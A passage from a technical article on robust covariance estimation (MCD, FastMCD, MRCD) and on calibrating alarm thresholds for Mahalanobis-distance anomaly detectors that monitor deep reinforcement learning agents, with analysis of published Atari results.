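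The operator chooses h, which can range from half of the n data points to all of them. The determinant of a covariance matrix is the product of the variances along its principal axes, and its square root is proportional to the volume of the ellipsoid that the matrix describes. The MCD therefore selects the h points whose covariance ellipsoid has the smallest volume. Rotating or rescaling the features multiplies the determinant for every subset by the same number, so it does not change which subset is selected.

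With h = 8, the ten readings in the example have 45 possible subsets. The eight clean readings have a variance of 0.875. Every other subset includes at least one 10, which makes its variance far larger, so the MCD selects the clean readings without any information about which ones they are.

Rousseeuw also proposed the smallest ellipsoid that covers h points. It resists outliers as well as the MCD does, but its error shrinks more slowly as the sample size n grows. According to *MCD estimators*, a software documentation page, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3) for the ellipsoid and n^(−1/2) for the MCD. Halving the error would therefore take eight times as much data with the ellipsoid and four times as much with the MCD.

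### The FastMCD algorithm

Trying every subset is impossible for realistic data. With 1,000 points and h = 750, the number of subsets has 243 digits. The MCD came into wide use only after 1999, when Rousseeuw and Katrien Van Driessen published an approximate algorithm called FastMCD. As Hubert and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works like this in p dimensions:

1. Draw p + 1 points at random and compute their mean and covariance.
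2. Measure the distance of all n points from this mean, using this covariance, and keep the h nearest.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h points, measure all n distances again, and keep the h nearest. This is a concentration step.
4. Repeat from many random starts, with two concentration steps each. Continue with the ten subsets that have the smallest determinants until they stop changing, and keep the best.

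A concentration step never increases the determinant. The average squared distance of any h points from their own mean, measured with their own covariance, is always p. Replacing them with the h points nearest to that mean under that covariance cannot raise the average, so the old ellipsoid is at least as large as it needs to be for the new points to average p. Among all ellipsoids for which the new points average p, the one given by their own mean and covariance has the smallest determinant, so the new determinant is no larger than the old one. Since there are finitely many subsets, the process has to stop.

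For example, suppose the algorithm starts from a bad subset of the ten readings that includes both outliers and omits −1.5 and −1. The subset's mean is 2.8 and its variance is 17.6. The outliers are 7.2 away from this mean, while the furthest clean reading is only 4.3 away, so the eight nearest readings are the clean ones. One concentration step therefore reduces the variance from 17.6 to 0.875.

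The algorithm does not always recover from a bad start and can settle on a subset that is not the best one overall. Having at least one start without outliers is safest, so FastMCD begins with as few points as possible. This works well in two dimensions, where three random points are all clean 42% of the time even if a quarter of the data are contaminated. The Atari detector has 50 dimensions, so a start needs 51 clean points. About one start in 216 is clean with 10% contamination, and about one in 2.4 million with 25%.

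A later algorithm, DetMCD, avoids random starts. It computes six rough estimates that outliers cannot easily distort, for example by using the ranks of the values rather than the values, and applies concentration steps to each. It gives the same answer every time and usually runs faster. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package of robust methods, includes both algorithms.

### Correcting and reweighting the estimate

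The h most compact points of a clean Gaussian cloud have less spread than the whole cloud, because the algorithm has cut off the tails. The MCD therefore multiplies the covariance by a consistency factor

$$c_0=\frac{\alpha}{F_{p+2}(q_\alpha)},\qquad \alpha=\frac{h}{n}$$

where q_α is the value below which a share α of the chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom falls, and F_{p+2} is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with p + 2 degrees of freedom.

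For the ten readings, p = 1 and α = 0.8, which gives a factor of about 2.3. This raises the variance from 0.875 to 2.0 and lowers the distance of the outliers from 114 to 50. The correction is too strong here because it assumes that the two discarded points were the tails of a Gaussian, when they were outliers. The factor matters less in 50 dimensions, where it is about 1.1 with h at three quarters of the data.

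A reweighting step then recovers clean points that the algorithm left out. It computes the robust distance of every point, keeps those below the 97.5% chi-squared quantile, and recalculates the mean and covariance from them. In the example, the cutoff is 5.02. The clean readings have distances of at most 1.1 and the outliers have distances of 50, so the same eight points remain. The correction factor for this milder trimming is only 1.17, and the outliers end up at a distance of about 97.

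### Robustness and efficiency

Rousseeuw measured resistance to outliers by the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that, if replaced with arbitrary values, can move an estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad point can do this to an ordinary mean. No sensible method can have a breakdown point above 50%, because once most of the points are bad, they could be mistaken for the good ones.

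A covariance estimate can break down in two ways. Its largest variance can grow without limit, or its smallest can shrink to zero, which leaves the matrix without an inverse. For data from a continuous distribution, the breakdown point of the MCD is

$$\frac{\min(n-h+1,\;h-p)}{n}$$

With 1,000 observations in 50 dimensions, h = 750 gives 25.1% and h = 525 gives 47.5%, the maximum.

Activations are not quite continuous, however, because many of them are exactly zero. The general formula replaces p with the largest number of data points that lie on a single flat surface of dimension p − 1. If a unit is inactive on 80% of the reference observations, those observations all lie on such a surface. With h at 75%, the MCD can then select a subset in which that unit is always zero, which makes the determinant of the subset's covariance zero. The ordinary covariance has this problem only if the unit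 is inactive on all the observations. Reducing 512 features to 50 components usually removes the problem, since each component mixes many units.

A small h makes the estimate more robust, but it wastes data when there is little contamination. Statisticians measure this by efficiency. An efficiency of 20% means that the MCD needs five times as many clean Gaussian points as the ordinary covariance to estimate the variances equally well. Hubert and colleagues give these values for large samples:

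| Version of the MCD | 2 dimensions | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| h is half the data | 6% | 20.5% |
| h is three quarters of the data | 26.2% | 45.9% |
| h is half the data, then reweighting | 45.5% | 82% |

Reweighting recovers much of the loss without lowering the breakdown point, so there is little reason to omit it.

### Small classes and many dimensions

The MCD requires h to be larger than p, and the usual advice is more than five data points per dimension. That means over 250 observations per action class in 50 dimensions and over 2,560 with all 512 features, and rare actions will often have fewer.

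Boudt, Rousseeuw and colleagues (2017), in *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator*, developed a version for this case, known as the MRCD. They first standardize each feature with its median and a robust measure of spread. They then look for the h points that minimize the determinant of a mixture:

$$K(H)=\rho\,T+(1-\rho)\,c\,S(H)$$

S(H) is the covariance of the subset H, c is the consistency factor, and T is a fixed, invertible target matrix, such as the identity. T makes the mixture invertible even if there are more dimensions than data points. The weight ρ is as small as possible while keeping the largest variance at most 50 times the smallest, both measured relative to the target. If the subset already satisfies this, ρ is zero and the target has no influence. Concentration steps still work with the mixture.

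For an agent's rare actions, it might be better to shrink the covariance estimate toward a robust estimate from the common actions than toward the identity. This would be a robust version of the compromise between a class's own covariance and the shared one. But if the target were estimated from contaminated data with a non-robust method, outliers would again distort the result.

Boudt and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated Gaussian data and placed the outliers in the direction where the clean data vary least. The table shows the mean squared error of the covariance for 800 points in 100 dimensions, with the identity as target and outliers at a distance of 50.

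| Share of outliers | h is half the data | h is three quarters | h is all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0026 | 0.0017 | 0.0012 |
| 20% | 0.0028 | 0.0019 | 1.11 |
| 40% | 0.0032 | 1.86 | 5.59 |

The error hardly changes as long as h is no larger than the number of clean points, but it rises several hundredfold or more when h exceeds that number. An unnecessarily small h roughly doubles the error in this table, which is a far smaller increase than an h that is too large produces.

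Boudt and colleagues recommend three quarters as a default, but they also show how to choose h from the data. In their example, six of 39 petrol samples measured by infrared contain added ethanol. They computed the estimate for a range of h and plotted the smallest determinant for each. The curve jumps at h = 34, where the subset must include a contaminated sample, so they chose 33, the number of clean samples. An operator could plot the same curve for each action class, but contamination that differs only slightly from the clean data may not cause such a clear jump.

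### What happened in the Atari games

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the preprint of their paper on the detector, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) measured how much contaminated reference data affect detection for an agent. They mixed one kind of contaminated observation into the reference data at a ratio of 0, 1% or 10%, then fitted both the classical and the robust distance. They tested each distance on a balanced set of new observations, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

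The table averages the published accuracies over the six games, with the threshold at the 95% chi-squared quantile. The averages cover 18 combinations of game and strength for noise, 18 for attacks, and 12 pairs of games for foreign scenes.

| Contamination | Distance | 0 | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Classical | 60.5% | 55.9% | 49.8% |
| Random noise | Robust | 82.3% | 80.1% | 61.2% |
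| Adversarial perturbations | Classical | 96.0% | 94.5% | 75.9% |
| Adversarial perturbations | Robust | 95.2% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Scenes from another game | Classical | 57.8% | 51.9% | 49.7% |
| Scenes from another game | Robust | 87.5% | 71.2% | 55.0% |

The robust distance stays accurate against adversarial perturbations when the reference data are contaminated. For the strongest attack on Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the accuracy of the classical distance fell from 98.4% with clean reference data to 81.2% at 10% contamination. The accuracy of the robust distance was 92.3% with clean data and 94.0% at 10% contamination.

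The robust distance helps much less with foreign scenes, such as frames from another game. With clean reference data, it distinguished Breakout frames from Asterix frames with 87.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 48.3% when 1% of the reference data were Asterix frames, and to 43.5% when 10% were. The classical distance scored 49.0% at 10% contamination, but it didn't work on this pair of games even with clean data, where it scored 50.6%.

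An accuracy of 43.5% on a balanced test means that the detector's false-alarm rate is 13 percentage points higher than its detection rate. The Asterix frames in the reference data therefore mask other Asterix frames and also make the detector flag clean Breakout frames more often than Asterix frames.

With 10% contamination, the robust distance still detected both kinds of foreign scene in Tutankham, a maze game, with accuracies of 91.1% and 95.6%. In the other five games, its highest accuracy was 59.8%.

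Even when the reference data are clean, the robust distance does much better than the classical one on noise and foreign scenes. This is also odd, because clean data have no outliers to exclude. A likely reason is that the features are not Gaussian. A few unusual but genuine situations may inflate the classical covariance just as contamination would, and the MCD leaves them out. The detector may therefore raise false alarms when those situations recur.

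### Why foreign scenes may defeat the robust fit

Zhang and colleagues note that both distances get worse as contamination increases, but they do not explain why the robust distance fails on foreign scenes at a contamination ratio far below its breakdown point. The explanations below are inferences that nobody has tested on these agents.

Contaminated observations that make up 10% of the whole reference set can be a majority of one action class. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 reference observations come from a foreign game. The network was not trained on frames like these, and because they resemble one another, it may choose the same action for nearly all of them. If all 1,000 fall in a class with 600 clean observations, they make up 62.5% of it. No estimator can be relied on when most of its data are contaminated. With h at half the class, the subset that the MCD selects may consist entirely of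 foreign frames.

Taking the minimum distance over action classes makes this worse, because if foreign frames count as normal for one class, the detector accepts all similar frames, however clean the other classes' data are.

This cannot be the whole explanation. In Breakout, 1% of Asterix frames was enough to cause the failure, which would be 100 frames against the 600 clean ones, or 14% of the class. The robust distance also resisted attacks well, although they might be expected to cause the same failure. The attack in these experiments pushes the policy towards the action it had ranked lowest, so the attacked frames would collect in the classes of unpopular actions.

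The difference may come from how similar the contaminated observations are to each other. Attacked frames come from all stages of the game and probably vary about as much as clean ones. Frames from another game may all produce nearly the same activations in a network that has learned to track a ball and a paddle. The MCD selects the most compact subset, and including a tight cluster of outliers can make a subset more compact.

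The size of this effect is easy to work out for identical outliers. If they make up a share δ of the subset, they multiply its determinant by about

$$(1-\delta)^p\,(1+\delta D^2)$$

compared with a subset of clean points only. The second factor is the penalty for including a distant cluster. The first is a reward, because identical points reduce the variance in every other direction, and the reward grows with the number of dimensions. Take a class with 10% identical outliers and h at three quarters of the data, so that δ = 0.133. In 10 dimensions the MCD excludes the cluster as soon as D² is above about 24. In 50 dimensions D² has to exceed 9,600, which is 98 standard deviations. For the class with 100 foreign frames and 600 clean ones, the figure is about 450 standard deviations.

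This does not contradict the breakdown point, which only guarantees that outliers cannot move the estimate arbitrarily far. Outliers at a moderate distance may still get into the subset and stay there. Rousseeuw regarded a good breakdown point as closer to a necessary condition for a method than a sufficient one. The calculation also fits the result below 50%. Once inside the subset, the cluster makes up 13% of it, compared with 10% of the full data, so it distorts the robust covariance more than the classical one. Real foreign frames are not identical, and the effect weakens as they vary more.

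A further weakness is that Zhang and colleagues applied ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) to the contaminated data before the fit. PCA is not robust, because a group of distant outliers can create high-variance directions. The effect here is uncertain, since the outliers may displace directions that describe the game, but PCA is also likely to keep the direction that separates them from the clean data, which should help a robust fit.

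### Checking the reference data before trusting the fit

An operator can check for most of these problems before using the detector. Rousseeuw advised running the robust and classical methods side by side, trusting the classical result if they agree and examining the points far from the robust fit if they differ. For an agent, the operator can plot each reference observation's robust distance against its classical distance, one action class at a time, and view the frames where the two disagree. This won't reveal a cluster that has pulled both fits toward itself, so the operator can also view some of the frames nearest to each class mean.

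Thinning the data, by keeping only one of every group of nearly identical observations, should also help. A frozen camera delivers the same picture at every time step, and a few minutes of this can produce the kind of tight cluster that the MCD tends to select. An attacker who can add observations to the reference data would have reason to create such a cluster too. Thinning shrinks the cluster to a few points, but it also makes the data a less accurate record of how often ordinary situations occur.

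Fitting one Gaussian to all the features, instead of separating them by action class, keeps the share of contamination at its overall level, so a 10% minority cannot become a majority in any class. Reducing the number of dimensions gives compact clusters less of an advantage in the fit, but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. To make the reduction robust, Hubert and colleagues suggest ROBPCA, a form of principal component analysis that uses the MCD.

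The most direct safeguard is a small set of observations recorded under supervision and checked. A few hundred may be too few to estimate a covariance in 50 dimensions, but they are enough to show whether the fitted model gives clean observations unusually high distances, as it seems to have done in Breakout.

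## Setting the alarm threshold

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more contaminated observations through. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the operator could calculate the threshold for any desired false-alarm rate. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so the operator has to correct the calculated threshold or estimate one from clean observations.

### The chi-squared threshold

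Take one action class whose features are Gaussian, with a known mean and covariance. Measure a feature vector along the principal axes of the covariance and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. This gives p independent standard normal values, and the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of their squares:

$$d^2=\sum_{i=1}^{p}u_i^2\;\sim\;\chi^2_p$$

For a clean observation, the squared distance is a sum of p independent squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean p and variance 2p. In 50 dimensions, that is a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 67.5 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%, 76.2 gives 1%, and 86.7 gives 0.1%.

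In practice the operator has to estimate the mean and covariance, which changes the distribution. Hardin and Rocke (1999), in *The Distribution of Robust Distances*, start from known results for the ordinary estimates. The distances of the reference observations themselves follow a scaled beta distribution. It has less spread than the chi-squared. New observations have more widely spread distances, because errors in the covariance add to the variation. If the class has n reference observations, the distance of a new one follows a scaled F distribution:

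$$d^2\;\sim\;\frac{p\,(n^2-1)}{n\,(n-p)}\,F_{p,\,n-p}$$

The table applies these results to independent Gaussian observations in 50 dimensions, with the threshold at 67.5.

| Observations in the class | Reference observations above the threshold | New clean observations above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 4.9% | 5.3% |

Heavy tails also raise the false-alarm rate. In image classifiers, the lengths of feature vectors vary more than they would under a Gaussian distribution. The multivariate Student-t distribution has this property because each sample is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random factor. With 10 degrees of freedom, its tails are only slightly heavier than a Gaussian's, but in 50 dimensions about 19% of clean observations would score above 67.5, even if the operator knew the mean and covariance exactly.

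### The effect of taking the smallest distance

The Atari detector scores an observation by D(s), its smallest distance to any action class. Zhang and colleagues treat this minimum as chi-squared too, but it is only bounded by a chi-squared variable. Suppose a clean observation belongs to class k. The minimum can't exceed the distance to class k, so for any threshold q

$$P\big(D(s)>q\big)\;\le\;P\big(d_k^2(s)>q\big)$$

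When q is the 95% quantile, the right-hand side is 5%, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. The rate is lower when another class lies closer to some of the observations that would be rejected using class k alone.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 0 in one class and mean 2 in the other, with variance 1 in both, and the threshold on the squared distance is 3.84, or 1.96 standard deviations. A clean observation from the class at 0 causes an alarm only if it is more than 1.96 away from both means. Values below −1.96 still cause alarms, but values between 1.96 and 3.96 don't because they are close enough to the other mean, and higher values almost never occur. The false-alarm rate is therefore 2.5%, half the nominal 5%.

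The effect can be much larger if the classes differ in spread. Suppose two classes in 50 dimensions have the same mean, but one has twice the variance in every direction. An observation from the compact class is half as far from the wide class as from its own, so its minimum distance exceeds 67.5 only if its distance from its own class exceeds 135. This happens for about one clean observation in a billion. A contaminated observation must also be that far from the compact class to cause an alarm, so the detection rate falls along with the false-alarm rate. If the classes are far apart, the minimum is nearly always the distance to the right class, and the false-alarm rate is close to 5%.

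### Correcting the threshold for robust distances

The chi-squared threshold is usually too low for robust distances. The MCD covariance is less precise than the ordinary covariance, so the distances in the tail spread out further. Hardin and Rocke proved that for large Gaussian samples, points far enough from the centre are independent of the MCD estimate, because they have almost no chance of entering the subset used to compute it. These points therefore behave like new observations, which suggests an F distribution for their distances. Hardin and Rocke (2005) report that the chi-squared approximation is poor even in quite large samples and that the F approximation gives accurate thresholds.

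With the consistency factor already applied to the covariance, the threshold for a false-alarm rate α is

$$q_\alpha=\frac{p\,m}{m-p+1}\;F_{p,\,m-p+1}(1-\alpha)$$

where F(1 − α) is the quantile that a share α of values exceed. The number m describes the precision of the MCD covariance, which varies from sample to sample about as much as an ordinary covariance computed from m points would. If m is 500 in 50 dimensions, the 5% threshold is 76.4. Keeping it at 67.5 would give a false-alarm rate of about 15.5%.

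Cerioli, Riani and Atkinson (2009), in *Controlling the size of multivariate outlier tests with the MCD estimator*, measured the error by simulation. They drew 50,000 clean Gaussian samples for each combination of sample size and dimension, fitted the MCD with h at about half the data, and counted how many points exceeded a threshold meant to flag 1%. These are the results for 10 dimensions:

| Method | 50 points | 100 points | 200 points | 500 points |
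|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD, chi-squared threshold | 26.6% | 13.1% | 5.3% | 2.2% |
| MCD, F threshold | 3.1% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Reweighted MCD, chi-squared threshold | 21.7% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The error of the chi-squared threshold grows with the dimension, and the simulations stop at 12 dimensions. For a class of 500 observations in 50 dimensions, the error would probably be larger than in the last column. Reweighting makes the covariance estimate more precise, but in small samples the false-alarm rate is still several times the intended rate.

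According to its abstract, *Outlier Detection in the Multiple Cluster Setting Using the Minimum Covariance Determinant* (2004) extends the F threshold to data with several clusters. An agent's action classes can serve as the clusters. Each class then has its own threshold, which is higher for rare actions, and the detector raises an alarm only if an observation's distance from every class exceeds that class's threshold. The method does not work for very small classes. Green warns in *hr05CriticalValue*, the documentation of an R function that computes the threshold, that m − p + 1 can be zero or negative, in which case the F distribution does not exist.

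*PCA leverage* (2015), a study of brain scans, reports the same problem with a procedure close to the Atari detector. The procedure computes MCD distances on principal components, and the chi-squared distribution gives many false positives. The paper uses the F distribution instead and mentions a further adjustment from earlier work, which multiplies all the distances by a constant so that their median matches the theoretical one. This adjustment is easy to apply to an agent's features, but it corrects only the scale, so it doesn't fix a tail that is too heavy.

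Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti (2026), in *Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails*, work out corrections for Student-t data. They found that the existing consistency factor for this distribution leaves a bias in finite samples. They simulated samples of 50 to 500 points in 2 to 8 dimensions and fitted smooth formulas for correcting both the covariance and the distance threshold. They set the threshold using 1,000 simulated samples and checked its false-alarm rate on another 1,000, since checking it on the first 1,000 would have been circular. An operator would have to extend the simulations to 50 dimensions, using the code they provide, and decide how heavy the tails of the features are.

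### What the Atari accuracies imply about false alarms

Zhang and colleagues' tables give accuracies at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but it is possible to infer something about the actual rates. Half of the test observations are contaminated. If t is the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the accuracy is

$$A=\frac{t+(1-f)}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=1+t-2A$$

In Breakout, with clean reference data and the strongest attack, the classical distance was 98.4% accurate and the robust distance 92.3%. If both caught every attack, their false-alarm rates were 3.2% and 15.4%, respectively. These are the highest possible rates, because at the same accuracy, any missed attacks would mean fewer false alarms.

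It is reasonable to assume that both detectors caught nearly all attacks. The classical detector must have caught at least 96.8% of them, because its false-alarm rate can't be negative. The robust covariance is usually smaller than the classical one, which makes robust distances larger, so the robust detector probably caught at least as many attacks. If it did, its false-alarm rate was between 12% and 15%.

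Both false-alarm rates fit the theory, since taking the minimum over action classes lowers the rate below 5% and the robust fit raises it above 5%. The accuracies aren't enough to determine how much of the robust distance's excess comes from an imprecise covariance estimate and how much from heavy tails.

The two detectors had very different false-alarm rates at the same nominal threshold. If clean scores followed the chi-squared distribution, these rates would correspond to thresholds of about 70 for the classical distance and 60 for the robust one. The robust version's lower effective threshold may explain part of its lead on noise and foreign scenes.

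On Breakout frames mixed with Asterix frames, accuracy was 50.6% for the classical distance and 87.9% for the robust one. If the clean test observations produced the same false-alarm rates as before, the classical distance caught at most 4.4% of the Asterix frames, while the robust distance caught about 90%. The classical distance would have caught more with a lower threshold, but the published accuracies do not show how many more. A fair comparison would give both detectors the same measured false-alarm rate, or use the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

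### Conformal calibration

The 2024 version of the Atari detector adds a way to set the threshold without assuming a Gaussian. Conformal calibration compares each new score with the scores of clean observations that played no part in fitting the model. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Divide the clean data into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Estimate the means and covariances from the fitting set only.
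3. Compute the score D for each of the n calibration observations and sort the scores.
4. Use the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

With 999 calibration observations and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest score. The detector can also report a p-value for each new observation s:

$$\text{p-value}(s)=\frac{1+\#\{i:D(s_i)\ge D(s)\}}{n+1}$$

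Here # counts the calibration observations that score at least as high as s. An alarm follows if the p-value is at most α.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 observations is equally likely. If the new observation is clean and exchangeable with the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, apart from ties, so it has a 5% chance of ranking among the top 50 of 1,000. This holds for any distribution of features and any score, however badly the Gaussian fits. Taking the minimum over action classes makes the chi-squared threshold too conservative, but this method avoids that problem because the calibration scores are also minimums.

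An alternative is to calibrate each class separately. *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) computes a p-value for every class and calls an observation an outlier only if all the p-values are at or below the alarm level. Its distance uses variances but ignores correlations, which makes it easier to estimate in many dimensions, but it would miss an observation that departs only from the usual correlations. With n calibration observations in a class, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% alarm level requires at least 19 per class.

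Lin and colleagues don't divide their data into fitting and calibration sets, so that they can use all of it. They acknowledge that this breaks exchangeability, because the class means and variances are estimated from the old observations but not the new one. Their exact guarantee covers a version that uses the true means and variances, and they study how quickly the practical version approaches it. When a full covariance is estimated from few observations, the gap can be enormous, as it was for the class of 100, so an operator should keep the two sets separate.

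The calibration data also have to be clean. If 10% of the calibration observations are contaminated and score above all the clean ones, the 5% threshold falls at the median of the contaminated scores. The detector then misses about half of all similar contamination, even if the fitted model separates it perfectly from clean data.

Even with a proper division, consecutive observations are not exchangeable. A frame recorded just after a calibration frame resembles it much more than a frame from another game does, and clean scores can drift within an episode. With 999 independent observations, the actual false-alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. If every 20 consecutive frames carry about as much information as one independent frame, the standard deviation is about 3 points, and a rate of 10% would not be surprising.

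Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, apply conformal calibration to a different detector for agents. They train several neural networks to reconstruct the next state from the current one, and raise an alarm only if the reconstruction errors of all the networks exceed the threshold. Their calibration set consists of consecutive transitions from a running policy, so the standard conformal guarantee does not cover it. Calibration on normal data can only limit false alarms, because normal data do not show how high unfamiliar transitions will score, although they describe the guarantee as one about the true positive rate.

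One remedy is to take a single randomly chosen observation from each of many separate episodes. If the episodes are exchangeable, these observations are exchangeable with a random observation from a new episode, but the method discards nearly all the data. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues instead adapt the calibration as a time series changes, weighting past scores with weights learned from the method's earlier predictions. This could help an agent whose normal observations change slowly, but a gradual fault might raise the threshold along with the scores.

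### From single steps to trajectories

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate per step raises an average of 50 false alarms over 1,000 steps. If the steps were independent, practically every episode of that length would contain at least one. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs. If the runs averaged ten steps, the 50 alarms would form about five separate incidents.

An operator who wants few episodes with any false alarm needs a much stricter threshold for each step. *Weighted likelihood estimation of multivariate location and scatter* (2017) gives the standard adjustment for n independent tests:

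$$\gamma=1-(1-\alpha)^{1/n}$$

Limiting the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 steps to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of 0.005% per step. In 50 dimensions, this raises the chi-squared threshold to 98.5, from 67.5 for a 5% rate per step. If contamination shifts the features by 6.3 standard deviations, which adds 40 to the average squared distance, the higher threshold reduces the detection rate at each step from 93% to 28%.

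Such a small false-alarm rate also depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where approximations are worst. Cerioli, Riani and Atkinson simulated samples of 100 clean points in 10 dimensions, using a similar adjustment that should have limited false alarms to 1% of samples. With the MCD and the chi-squared threshold, 88.8% of samples had at least one false alarm. The F threshold reduced this to 5.0%, still five times the target.

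Summing the scores of several steps often detects contamination better than judging each step alone. The sum of ten independent distances in 50 dimensions follows a chi-squared distribution with 500 degrees of freedom, and its 5% threshold is 553, or 55.3 per step. If contamination raises the average distance from 50 to 60, a detector that looks at single steps catches 25% of the contaminated observations, while one that sums ten steps catches about 90% of the contaminated windows.

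Correlation removes much of the advantage of summing distances over ten steps. If the distances at any two steps have a correlation of 0.5, the sum varies much more, its 5% threshold rises to about 630, and the detection rate falls to a little over a third. Correlation also weakens a rule that requires five flagged steps out of ten. With independent steps and a 5% false alarm rate for each, this rule would cause a false alarm in about one window in 16,000, but when steps are correlated, a single run of falsely flagged steps can trigger it.

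Longer windows make persistent changes easier to find, but they delay the alarm and dilute a disturbance that lasts only a step or two. Mittag and colleagues include a detector that uses time-series features in their benchmark, and they name the choice of window length as a main limitation of it. A pooled distance also ignores the order of the steps within its window. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues therefore extract time-series features from the observations themselves and pass them to an ensemble of isolation forests, which are anomaly detectors built from random decision trees. In their tests, this method, DEXTER, did better than existing detectors for agents and better than statistical methods for finding sudden changes in a sequence.

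Conformal calibration can handle the correlation if the operator applies it to whole episodes. The operator records the highest step or window score in each clean calibration episode. With 99 episodes and α = 5%, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maximums. If a new clean episode is exchangeable with the 99, the chance that it contains any false alarm is at most 5%, however strongly its steps depend on one another. However, this method needs many episodes. With only 20, the threshold is the highest score in the whole calibration set, so a single odd episode can determine it.

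### How many alarms are real

If contamination is rare, most alarms can be false even with a good detector. If a share π of observations is contaminated, then

$$P(\text{contaminated}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one observation in 1,000 is contaminated, the detection rate is 95% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Out of a million observations, 1,000 are contaminated and the detector catches 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or about 2%, are real.

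The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate. Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would give only 1,000 real alarms against the same 49,950 false ones.

An operator reviewing a recording can directly control the share of alarms that are false. Lin and colleagues do this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of the N observations, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/N, and flags the k observations with the smallest p-values. If the p-values are valid and independent, on average at most a share α of the flagged observations are clean. The procedure needs a large calibration set. With 999 calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so in a recording of 1,000 observations at α = 5% the procedure flags either at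 least 20 observations or none.

An alarm is also more likely to be real when contamination comes in bursts and the operator judges whole episodes. For example, one observation in 1,000 is contaminated if episodes are 1,000 steps long and one in 50 contains a burst of 50 contaminated steps. Suppose a detector calibrated on whole episodes catches 95% of the contaminated episodes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 episodes, it correctly flags 19 and falsely flags 49, so 28% of its alarms are real.

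## Testing the detector on noise, faults and unaware attacks

A good threshold limits false alarms, but measuring how many contaminated observations the detector catches requires testing it on them. Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on the activations of trained Atari policies, using clean reference data and attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Later benchmarks cover many more kinds of fault, but they apply the Mahalanobis distance to an agent's observations rather than its activations.

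### Five distances in six Atari games

Zhang and colleagues compared the classical and robust distances with three simpler ones. The plain Euclidean distance treats the features as independent, each with a standard deviation of 1. The standardized Euclidean distance divides each feature by its own standard deviation but ignores correlations. The shared-covariance distance is the version Lee and colleagues used for images.

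The table averages the accuracies in their main results, with the threshold at the 95% chi-squared quantile. Each average covers 12 conditions, two per game. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Contamination | Plain Euclidean | Standardized Euclidean | Shared covariance | Classical | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 50.2% | 52.5% | 54.9% | 57.3% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 71.1% | 93.2% | 93.8% | 95.4% | 95.3% |
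| Scenes from another game | 51.5% | 54.9% | 56.8% | 59.3% | 86.4% |

Attacks were the easiest contamination to detect. An attack has to change the features in a coordinated way to make the policy rank first the action it had ranked lowest, whereas random noise isn't designed to change the ranking. In Breakout, the robust distance was 90.8% accurate at detecting an attack that changed pixels by 0.001, but only 63.2% accurate at detecting noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about twenty times as large.

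The standardized Euclidean distance scored only about two points below the classical distance against attacks. Principal component analysis may explain this, because it produces components that are uncorrelated over the reference data as a whole. If Zhang and colleagues computed all five distances on those components, a full covariance could add only the correlations within each action class. Separate covariances scored only 1.6 to 2.5 points higher on average than a shared one.

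The results for the plain Euclidean distance are hard to interpret because the chi-squared threshold assumes features with a variance of 1, and without standardization the features could have any variance. In ten of the 24 noise and foreign-scene conditions, the distance's accuracy was 50.0%, as it would be if the detector had flagged every observation or none. The plain distance might still rank contaminated observations above clean ones, but accuracy at this threshold can't show whether it does.

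### The best and worst cases

In Enduro, a driving game, the classical distance was 50.5% accurate against noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the robust distance was 86.7% accurate. The robust distance was 95.9% accurate in each of the other five Enduro conditions, which included stronger noise, two attacks and scenes from two other games. The identical accuracy across such different tests strongly suggests that the detector caught nearly every contaminated observation in them and lost accuracy only through false alarms. If so, its false-alarm rate was 8.2%, and it caught about 82% of the observations with the weaker noise.

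In Enduro, the classical distance was 99.4% accurate against both attacks, so by the same reasoning its false-alarm rate was at most 1.2%. It therefore caught only about 2% of the observations with weaker noise. Different effective thresholds may again explain part of the difference between the two distances.

Both distances failed when Zhang and colleagues showed scenes from SpaceInvaders to an agent trained on Asterix. The classical distance was 49.4% accurate and the robust distance 46.4%. The same agent's robust detector was 95.0% accurate on Breakout scenes, so it probably raised false alarms on no more than 10% of Asterix frames. At a 10% false-alarm rate, it would have flagged about 3% of the SpaceInvaders frames.

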